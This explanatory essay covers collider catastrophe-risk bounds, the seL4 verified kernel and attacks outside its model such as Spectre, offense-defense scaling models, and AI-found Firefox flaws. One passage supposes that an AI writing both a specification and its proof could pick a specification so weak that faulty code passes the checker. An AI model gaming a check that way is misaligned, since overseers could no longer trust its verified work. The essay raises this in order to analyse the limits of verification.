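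With 6 billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 100,000 risk of destroying the Earth corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues' main bound on the risk from RHIC's ten years of operation was 1 in 50 million, which corresponds to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that period their bound adds up to 100%, so it doesn't exclude the Earth's destruction.

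For comparison, Kent used a British policy on radioactive waste that tolerates at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaled up to everyone on Earth, that limit becomes about 10^−15 per year, and much lower still if future generations count. This standard leaves out the benefits of the research. Kent accepted that they could matter but thought they couldn't make a risk negligible. He also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to take part in such debates, but four of the five members of the group that later assessed the LHC worked at CERN.

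The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an upper bound, the largest risk of RHIC destroying the Earth that is consistent with the evidence, and not Kent's estimate of the actual risk. Kent said that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. He objected to treating the cosmic-ray bounds as sufficient without that theory.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A very small bound can still be misleading if the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this in a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then:

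P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report provides only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that a catastrophe would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were wrong:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the report's figure further would hardly change the total.

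An error rate of one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Dar and colleagues' argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

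The weak point of the calculation is P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk falls to about two in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues make the related point that a gap in the cosmic-ray argument doesn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. The early reasoning about black holes turned out to be inadequate, yet closer study still found no danger. Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who assumes a very low P(X|not A) needs an argument for it. In their example for the LHC, someone who would accept 1,000 expected deaths and assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed would have to show that P(X|not A) was below 0.15%. Their formula can therefore be used to work out what a safety case has to establish, but not to show that the LHC was dangerous.

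Independent arguments reduce this problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both fail only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, the risk from faulty arguments falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if both arguments depend on an assumption that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, that risk rises again to about one in 10 million. Kent warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets overlap in this way, because the cosmic-ray argument also needs theory to predict how strangelets would form and move.

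Giddings and Mangano's arguments complement each other. Black holes should lose their charge through a quantum process similar to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the principles behind both processes, black holes might not evaporate, but they would probably also keep their charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would then show that they were harmless. The white dwarf argument depends mostly on gravity and ordinary matter at distances much larger than the black hole, where well-tested laws apply.

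### Hazards with no natural counterpart

This method requires a natural process that matches the new activity in every respect that affects the danger. For colliders, that includes the energy and type of the particles, the speed and lifetime of the debris, and the material that stops it. The process must also have happened often enough to give a useful bound on the risk, in places where people could see the damage.

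The comparison has to be repeated for each new machine. CERN shut down the LHC in mid-2026 for an upgrade, and the improved version should start in 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). It will make more collisions at about the same energy. The search for black holes at the LHC has found none so far. Data that its CMS detector recorded from 2016 to 2018 exclude their production up to 11.4 TeV, or 88% of the available energy (Actu Alt Plus, 2026, *10 millions de milliards de collisions au LHC*).

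A 100 TeV collider would have to be compared with cosmic rays about 50 times as energetic as those that match the LHC. Such rays exist but are much rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, ruled out the production of stable charged black holes at such a collider. CERN has proposed a Future Circular Collider, but Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, says its construction is far from guaranteed.

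Recent work on collider safety also deals with more ordinary dangers. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) cites studies of helium leaks, earthquakes and evacuation, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) discusses radiation and equipment damage from stray beams. The older question of how much risk is acceptable remains open. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) calls CERN's past arguments naive for treating a risk as acceptable if it was small or comparable to natural extinction risks, and predicts that such arguments would meet much stronger resistance today.

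Vacuum decay could become a hazard without a natural counterpart. According to *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of physicists, no known natural process comes close to triggering it, but extremely advanced technology might. Cosmic rays provide no evidence about a device that concentrates energy, or arranges the underlying fields, in a way nature never has.

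Tegmark and Bostrom say their bound doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology. Meteorites have released more energy than a nuclear bomb, but no natural event has destroyed hundreds of cities in a day. Evolution has produced a vast number of pathogens, but natural selection favours those that spread, while a designer could combine traits for their lethality.

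## The seL4 kernel and proofs that exclude a class of attacks

Programmers can't point to a long record of survival to show that a new program is safe, as physicists can with particle collisions, which cosmic rays have long produced in nature. But programmers build the system they want to protect, so they can design it to make a proof of safety possible. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Australian researchers finished proving correct on 29 July 2009.

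The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It determines which memory each program can use, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything else too. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that ordinary operating systems are hard to secure because they have tens of millions of lines of code, and a rule of thumb in software engineering is that every 1,000 lines contain one to three bugs. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines because its designers moved everything they could out of it, including file systems, networking and device drivers.

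### What the researchers proved

The researchers wrote a specification, an exact description of what the kernel may do in response to any request from a program. They then proved that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. Later proofs showed that the specification isolates programs from each other, so that one can't change another's data, read its secrets or take its resources without permission. Because the code follows the specification, it isolates programs too. If a car runs its music player and its brakes on seL4, an attacker who takes over the music player can't use it to overwrite the brake software. But this protection depends on the setup, and it fails if an engineer gives the music player write access to the brake software's memory.

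The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. Heiser estimates that the proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. The whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

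The proofs don't cover every version of seL4. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, the kernel has proofs that its code is correct and that it enforces isolation. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed the same set of proofs for 64-bit Arm in August. For 64-bit Intel processors, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the code is correct but no proof of isolation. All of these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most modern computers have several.

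### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs by using an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. Suppose a program stores a visitor's name in an array of ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, and a counter i gives the next free slot:

1. Set i to 0.
2. If i is less than 10 and the visitor has typed another letter, write the letter in slot i, add 1 to i and repeat this step. Otherwise, stop.

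The invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ 10. It is true at the start, when i is 0. If it is true before a repetition of step 2, the program writes only when i is less than 10, so the letter goes into one of the slots from 0 to 9. Adding 1 then makes i at most 10, so the invariant is still true. It therefore remains true after any number of repetitions, and the program never writes outside the array, however many letters the visitor types.

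If the programmer had written "at most 10" instead of "less than 10", the program could write to slot 10, which doesn't exist. The proof would fail at that step, even though tests with names of up to ten letters would all pass. A larger error of this kind, known as a buffer overflow, can let an attacker type so much that the excess replaces part of the program with the attacker's instructions.

The defender doesn't need to list such attacks to exclude them. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, an essay on proofs about software, gives the example of an online service that adds positive numbers. Suppose someone proves only that the service's output is always positive. If an attacker could make the service run any code he liked, he could make it output zero, which would contradict the proof. The proof therefore excludes every method of gaining that much control, including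 methods nobody has invented yet.

A weak specification permits a lot of harm. If it requires only that the service's outputs be positive, an attacker who could make the service return 7 for every sum wouldn't violate it. To exclude that attack, the specification has to require the correct sum.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Two theorems seem to rule out such proofs. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem shows that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first one on itself and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "it stops" and stopping if the result is "it runs forever". The result would be wrong either way. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about a program's behaviour that is true of some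 programs and false of others, such as whether it ever outputs zero. Unlike the difficulty of problems in coNP, this limit would remain even with unlimited computing time.

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from these theorems that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited. Spring adds that even a phone with 4 GB of memory has far too many possible states to check one by one. The paper recommends that defenders concentrate on repairing flaws quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

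That is sensible advice for most existing software, but the theorems rule out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. A method that sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible, and a defender can refuse to run any program that gets this result. A proof also does not have to check states one by one, as the array example shows. Spring accepts that specialised tools can prove particular properties of particular systems.

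The designers of seL4 used this freedom. For example, the kernel never sets aside extra memory for itself while it runs. A program that requests something from the kernel has to supply the necessary memory from its own share, so no program can make the kernel run out of memory. The designers didn't have to search for attacks of this kind because the design rules them all out.

Size matters even more, because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, according to Heiser. Mainstream kernels have about 1,000 times as much code as a microkernel like seL4. If their specifications were also 1,000 times as long, proving one correct would take about a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years with the methods of 2009.

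### Attacks from outside the model

A proof about a computer is really a proof about a mathematical model of it. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where the model could differ from the real machine:

- The hardware has to work as described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents.
- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors have to be correct, including the code that manages caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data.
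- The 1,200 lines that start the kernel have to leave it in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, must not overwrite the kernel.
- For secrecy, attackers must not learn anything from how long operations take. The foundation acknowledges that this assumption is false on real hardware, so the proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing.

The specification could also be wrong. Heiser points out that nobody can prove it matches what people expect of the kernel, because those expectations are informal.

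Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, exploits timing. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor cancels the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can induce a wrong prediction that makes the processor read a secret digit, say 7, and then fetch item 7 from a list of ten. The attacker then measures how long each item takes to read. Item 7 is the fastest because it is still in the cache, and this reveals the digit.

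The kernel's code never violates its specification during a Spectre attack, and the leak can't appear in the model because the model doesn't include time. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* shows that developers added defences against Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown, to the version for Intel-type processors. That version had no proof of secrecy, but such a proof wouldn't have excluded Spectre.

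Researchers are now trying to include timing in the proofs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how a kernel can give programs separate parts of the shared caches and, whenever it switches between programs, clear the remaining traces and wait for a fixed time. This should block leaks through those traces without a list of the attacks that use them. However, the kernel can do this only if the processor provides a way to clear all the traces, and the accompanying paper (Sison, 2026) makes the proof conditional on such hardware.

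### Flaws in and around the proofs

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a case in more than 15 years where the verified code departs from its specification. By the rule of thumb, 10,000 lines of ordinary code would contain 10 to 30 bugs. The foundation is judging its own product, but it also cites an independent test of CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which the testers' program found no wrong output code, even after about six years of processor time.

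However, developers have found defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical defect in all earlier versions for 32-bit Arm, including verified ones. A program could keep its permission to use a piece of memory after that memory was no longer mapped in its address space, and then ask the kernel to clean the matching part of the cache. The kernel crashed because it didn't check whether the memory was still mapped. The proof had not ruled out this crash because it assumed that managing the cache never affects the kernel's behaviour. Four months earlier, Heiser had listed crashes among the failures that the verification rules out, subject to its assumptions.

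The same release fixed a flaw that could give an attacker full control of the kernel in an unverified version for Intel-type processors. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover in the autumn of 2026 and fixed more flaws, several of which Anthropic had reported.

An audit like this is much easier when people know where to look. *Which code is verified?*, an answer on the seL4 forum, explains that every line of C in a verified version has a proof, falls under a stated assumption or never runs as part of the kernel. If anything is missing, the proof fails. Defenders therefore have a complete list of the code they still need to check by other means, though attackers can read it too.

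### Proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed to prove software correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption and a messaging program, in a language designed for proofs. An automatic checker confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. Supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable verification by hand. At that rate, seL4's 11 person-years would shrink to between three and seven person-months, but the agents proved full correctness only for selected parts. For the rest, they proved only that the program wouldn't fail with errors such as writing outside an array. Tests, trials with other software or human review found some defects that the checker had missed.

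AI can also prove many of the theorems in the existing seL4 proof. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of a collection of them. Humans had already worked out what those theorems should state, which is a large part of verification.

The length of a proof is no longer a serious obstacle. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of computer-checked proof in 24 days, more than 200 times as many as in the original seL4 proof. The agents were proving the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a kind of mathematical symmetry. They had about 15,000 pages of published human arguments to follow, but the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in those arguments that Axiom had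 to resolve.

As with the Pythagorean puzzle, people can check the proof without trusting whatever produced it, but they still have to read the specification. An AI that writes both could make its task easy by choosing a specification so weak that faulty code satisfies it, and the checker would accept the proof.

### Systems without a complete specification

For many systems, nobody can write a complete specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that researchers lack adequate mathematical models even for some ordinary software, such as programs that run many processes at once. The difficulty is greater for a power grid or a city, where the outcome also depends on what people do. Anjana Rajan, a former US cybersecurity official, argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component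 behaves exactly as proved.

Supporters of formal proof reply that proofs are still possible for bounded components. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* accepts that a superintelligence would have too much freedom for a concise specification, but proposes isolating most components from the complexity of the outside world and proving what each one does. Dividing the work also reduces the effort. If effort grows with the square of the specification's length, verifying ten equal parts separately takes a tenth of the effort of verifying the whole, although Heiser calls this optimistic because the parts' specifications together would be longer than the original.

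In the essay's example of an AI shopping agent, a small verified program could stand between the agent and the shops and block any order that exceeds the customer's credit limit, whatever led the agent to place it. The program couldn't determine whether the customer needs the goods, or stop the agent from talking him into raising the limit. Similarly, engineers could prove that the software of a DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a given list, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on it.

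## Borders and missiles: who gains when both sides invest more

The proofs about seL4 hold however much an attacker invests, as long as their assumptions are true. Most defenders have no such proof, and how well they do depends on how much each side invests. If two neighbouring countries both double their armies, or if AI raises the productivity of attackers and defenders equally, it isn't obvious who gains.

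### Offense-defense theory

Political scientists have long studied a related subject, the offense-defense balance, mainly for wars over territory. The balance is how much an attacker achieves for its investment compared with what the defender invests. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that states feel more threatened by one another when attacking is easier than defending, which gives them more reason to attack first. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1.

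It is tempting to treat that ratio as fixed, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that it can change as both sides grow, even if neither gains on the other. They start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. Success might mean land captured, troops that break through or the probability of winning. From this function they derive two measures:

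- Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does when the defender invests R times as much, or F(D/R, D).
- Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker reaches a chosen level of success S*, or D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}. A higher value means an easier attack.

If growth on both sides first raises these measures and later lowers them, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

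### A border with ten points

Their simplest example is an invasion. The attacker can strike at any of N points along a border, and the defender doesn't know which, so he spreads his forces evenly. Defending is easier than advancing, so the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force at a point to break through there. Because of crowding, neither side can usefully put a force larger than M at one point.

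Suppose that there are 10 points, that B is 2 and that M is one unit. An attacker with a whole number of units, up to 10, does best by sending one unit to each of A points. Each defending unit cancels two attacking units, so the force that breaks through is

E[S] = A × (1 − 2D/10)

or zero if the bracket is negative.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Total that breaks through | Attackers needed to get one unit through |
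|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | impossible |

With one unit on each side, the attacker meets only a tenth of the defender's army, which stops a fifth of the attacking force. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. With a second unit on each side, the attacker can strike at two points, and more troops get through in total. A third unit leaves the total unchanged, because the thicker line stops as many additional troops as the attacker adds. From the fourth unit on, it stops more than the attacker adds, so the total falls. At five units, the defender has half a unit everywhere, enough to stop the largest force that an attacker can use at one point. At this stage, called saturation, an attacker with 1,000 units would do no better than one with five.

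That last result holds only for a single battle, because the model has no second wave of attackers or reinforcements. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth. They cite a much more complex model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, that also predicts OD-scaling.

The Normandy landings of 1944 had both features. The Allies used disinformation to make the Germans defend many possible landing sites, then concentrated on five beaches, one of which became congested. If both armies had been far larger, the Germans could have held every site they considered plausible, and the Allies would have had little room to land more troops at once. If both had been far smaller, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything. In 1940, Germany invaded France through a gap in the Maginot Line, which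 France had left partly because of the cost of fortifying it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

The border model counts how many troops get through, but under the one-success condition it matters only whether any do. An evenly spread defence of fewer than five units then fails completely against even one full attacking unit. A defender with four units would do better to put half a unit at each of eight randomly chosen points. An attacker who can strike only one point would fail four times out of five, but one who can send a few soldiers to all ten would still be certain to succeed. The defender needs a fifth unit to cover the remaining two points.

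Saturation also depends on the limit M. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a contest without one. Whoever commits more to a point wins it, and the attacker needs to win only one of n points. The budgets, X for the defender and Y for the attacker, have to hold only on average. If both sides play as well as possible, the defender's chance of holding every point is

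X / (2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY / (2X) otherwise.

With ten points to defend and equal budgets, the defender has a 5% chance of success. They need 10 times the attacker's budget for a 50% chance and 100 times for 95%. Doubling both budgets doesn't change these odds, because the attacker can put twice as much into a single point.

### Missiles and drones

Growth can also favour the attacker indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a model of missile defence from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. An attacker fires A missiles at a warship, which fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. A missile faces D/A interceptors, and all of them miss with probability (1 − P)^(D/A), so the expected number of hits is

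E[S] = Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A)

When missiles and interceptors are equal in number, the exponent is 1 and the expected hits are Q·A·(1 − P), which grow in proportion to A. If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. If a single hit sinks the ship, its chance of survival falls from about 35% with ten on each side to about 1 in 38,000 with 100.

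The defender can make up for this by outspending the attacker, and the required ratio of interceptors to missiles rises slowly as the attack grows. With three interceptors per missile, an attack of 100 missiles produces 0.4 expected hits. With six per missile, an attack of 10,000 produces about 0.3. These figures assume that interceptors miss independently, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may also fool the others sent at the same missile.

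For its defence to reach saturation, the ship would have to surround itself with enough interceptors to block every path a missile could take. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way or destroy one another, and a ship can carry only so many. They therefore expect adding missiles on both sides to always favour the attacker.

Interceptors in space have the additional problem that each satellite in low orbit passes over a given launch site only briefly, so most of the fleet is always elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, an assessment of the Trump administration's planned missile shield, cites an American Physical Society estimate that defending against ten solid-fuel missiles launched together from North Korea would, in theory, take 40,000 interceptors. That is 4,000 per missile, and building and launching them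 could cost about $1 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of defending against just one or two liquid-fuel missiles at $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. The United States considered a similar system, Brilliant Pebbles, about 35 years ago, and FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) says the number of satellites was already the main point of dispute.

Even a militarily dominant country may not stop every attack. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during its 39-day war with the United States in early 2026. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars.

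Drones might make it easier for defenders to reach saturation, because they could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider OD-scaling plausible for swarms but far from certain. In February 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS judged that existing air defences could cope with a few drones but that autonomous swarms would quickly overwhelm them.

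Simulated defences do better. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), defending drones intercepted 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs, but the simulation was idealised and counted an interception whenever a defender came close enough. Even at that rate, a swarm of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one drone through, if each drone's outcome were independent of the others.

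Nobody can yet say reliably how many defenders are enough. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compares three models of a battle against 50 drones whose weapons outrange the defenders'. The number of defenders needed is 21, 52 or 65, depending on the model. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) found sharp boundaries between success and failure in their simulations, and report that intuition and simple calculations often can't predict where such boundaries lie. A defender could therefore be just short of saturation without knowing it.

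### Four conditions for OD-scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also occur without them:

1. Local defense superiority: if the defender fully covers a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
2. Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender fully covers every point.
3. Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to achieve something significant at one or more points.
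4. Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something significant if it does so at any point.

They argue that the search for unknown software flaws follows the same pattern, because a flaw the defender has found and repaired counts as a covered point.

The fourth condition allows for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The security truism can therefore be true and the defender can still eventually win, provided the first two conditions hold.

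For catastrophic threats, the third condition probably holds today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Half of the fourth condition holds by definition, because one existential catastrophe is enough for the defence to fail. The other half, that humanity is safe if every attack on the list fails, holds only if the list includes every possible threat.

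The first condition, that full coverage stops an attack, holds for some threats but not others. A good vaccine that everyone receives in time could stop a particular virus. No existing defence reliably stops a large salvo of nuclear missiles, and nothing could stop vacuum decay once it had begun. For threats like these, the defender has to cover an earlier step, for example by preventing anyone from launching the missiles.

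The second condition can hold even if the number of possible attacks is infinite, because the number of defensive measures needed matters more. An invader can cross a border at infinitely many places, but ten garrisons may still cover them all because each guards a whole stretch. Chris Said, commenting on an essay about the balance between attack and defence by the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, worries that people might need hundreds of vaccines against hundreds of engineered viruses, and doubts that broad vaccines can solve this. He mentions two alternatives that would each work against many viruses at once: isolation and sterilising technology such as ultraviolet light. He dislikes both, and fears that widespread ultraviolet light could harm people's immune systems.

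*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of computer security, includes both possibilities. If a defender divides a fixed budget s evenly among N points and each point is protected only by its own share, the protection at each is s/N, which approaches zero as N grows. If what the defender learns at one point helps just as much at every other point, the protection at each is N times its own share, which is s for any N.

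The number of points may also grow as both sides invest more. If the border has 20 points instead of 10, the defender needs ten units to saturate it instead of five. Doubling both armies from four units to eight would then leave the defender with the same number of units per point, and the force that breaks through would double from 0.8 to 1.6. Growth helps the defender only if it outpaces the number of points, which new technology can increase.

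The outcome also depends on how fast each side works. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), defenders have to discover and repair software flaws while attacks on those flaws multiply. In one example, the expected total is 34 successful attacks. Doubling both sides' capability raises the attackers' net growth rate from 0.15 to 0.55, but the defenders' discovery rate only from 0.25 to 0.50. Attacks then grow faster than defenders discover flaws, so the expected total becomes infinite, even though repairs are six times as fast.

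Even where all four conditions hold, the defender has to survive long enough to reach saturation. As the two armies in the border model grow from one unit to five, the defender is in most danger in the middle, and a country that permanently falls at two or three units never gains the advantage it would have had at five. The defender also has to keep pace with the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that OD-scaling matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

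### The historical record

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues from the history of war that technology rarely shifts the balance between attack and defence dramatically. Deaths in war per head of population varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving hackers or defenders a decisive advantage, and cheaper genetic sequencing hasn't led to a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. A hacker needs good security, and an invader has to hold conquered territory. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

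The main reply is that war deaths don't measure the balance. Ben Stewart, another commenter, points out that they depend on many other things, and that castles favoured defenders until cannons could destroy them. War deaths may not even rise with the attacker's advantage. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a model in which states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage. A large advantage makes war likely but short and relatively small, while an intermediate one leads to costly arming and to longer, more destructive wars. The balance could therefore shift a lot while the death rate stayed steady.

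Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) adds that a temporary advantage can be enough. States have conquered or wiped out other societies many times, and the conquerors' later need to defend themselves didn't help the victims. O'Keefe also doubts that every attacker needs a defence against its own weapons, since an AI that poisoned the atmosphere might not need breathable air. The commenter Wei Dai makes the same objection about someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon.

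O'Keefe finds one worrying trend in Tabarrok's data. Wars that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide did not occur before 1600 but happened several times a century afterwards. A reader replied that this may show only that more of the world now fights at the same time, which O'Keefe called a good point. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's population, a larger share than many later wars did, but hardly affected the global rate.

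Historical data are weakest for the worst cases. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, notes that Tabarrok's graph can't include a full-scale nuclear war. It also leaves out weapons that states could have built but didn't, such as nuclear bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactive contamination. Perhaps fewer than ten governments have been able to choose whether to build them, so their restraint is evidence from a small sample. Tabarrok's data count against the idea that every powerful new technology soon upsets the balance, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who doesn't care whether he survives.

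It is also unclear how to measure the balance directly. O'Keefe stresses that it describes a particular pair of opponents and a particular territory, not the world as a whole. Critics have long objected that the same weapon can serve both attack and defence. In an H-Diplo/ISSF forum, the cybersecurity scholar Rebecca Slayton argues that one can't separate information technology from the skills needed to use it. She proposes comparing those skills and the complexity of each side's task instead, and thinks defence is usually, but not always, more complex.

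Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid part of this problem by defining the balance separately for each objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. The result still depends on the unit of investment. Dollars are easy to count, but the same sum can be a much greater sacrifice for one side than for the other. The size of that sacrifice is often what matters most for strategy, and it is hard to measure.

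## Firefox and AI bug hunting: can a defender find every flaw?

In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, released a version that fixed 271 security flaws found by one AI model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "The defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. That would be saturation, the point at which growing investment on both sides leaves the attacker no flaws to exploit. Browsers are a hard test of this claim because they must process whatever websites send them, and skilled people have searched them for flaws for many years.

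### What the models found

The Firefox team began in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to the 271 fixes in Firefox 150. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the team fixed 423 security flaws in April, including those 271, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the others. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with older techniques. AI models therefore found at least four-fifths of the total.

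A few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had a bad reputation because they looked plausible but were often wrong, and checking them took much longer than producing them. Better models were one reason for the change. The other was a better "harness", the software that lets a model run programs and test its ideas:

1. The harness gives the model a part of the code, tells it that there is a bug there, and asks it to build a test case that triggers the bug.
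2. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis and writes the test case.
3. The harness runs the test case. If nothing goes wrong, the model revises its hypothesis or drops it.
4. Engineers remove duplicates, rate the severity of each flaw, write a fix and release it.

A working test case is a witness, so engineers can confirm a flaw quickly without trusting the model.

Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. One involved a table with more than 65,535 rows. Firefox stored a value in the table's layout in 16 bits, which can't hold a number larger than that. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of partly random inputs until something breaks, had missed the flaw for years.

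Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. However, the team generally bases this rating on the type of crash, without checking whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. A single flaw is rarely enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox.

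### Mozilla's argument

Any one version of Firefox has, almost trivially, a finite number of defects. Infinitely many web pages may trigger the same flaw, but the program has a finite length, so engineers have only finitely many places to correct. The claim that defenders can find every defect is much stronger.

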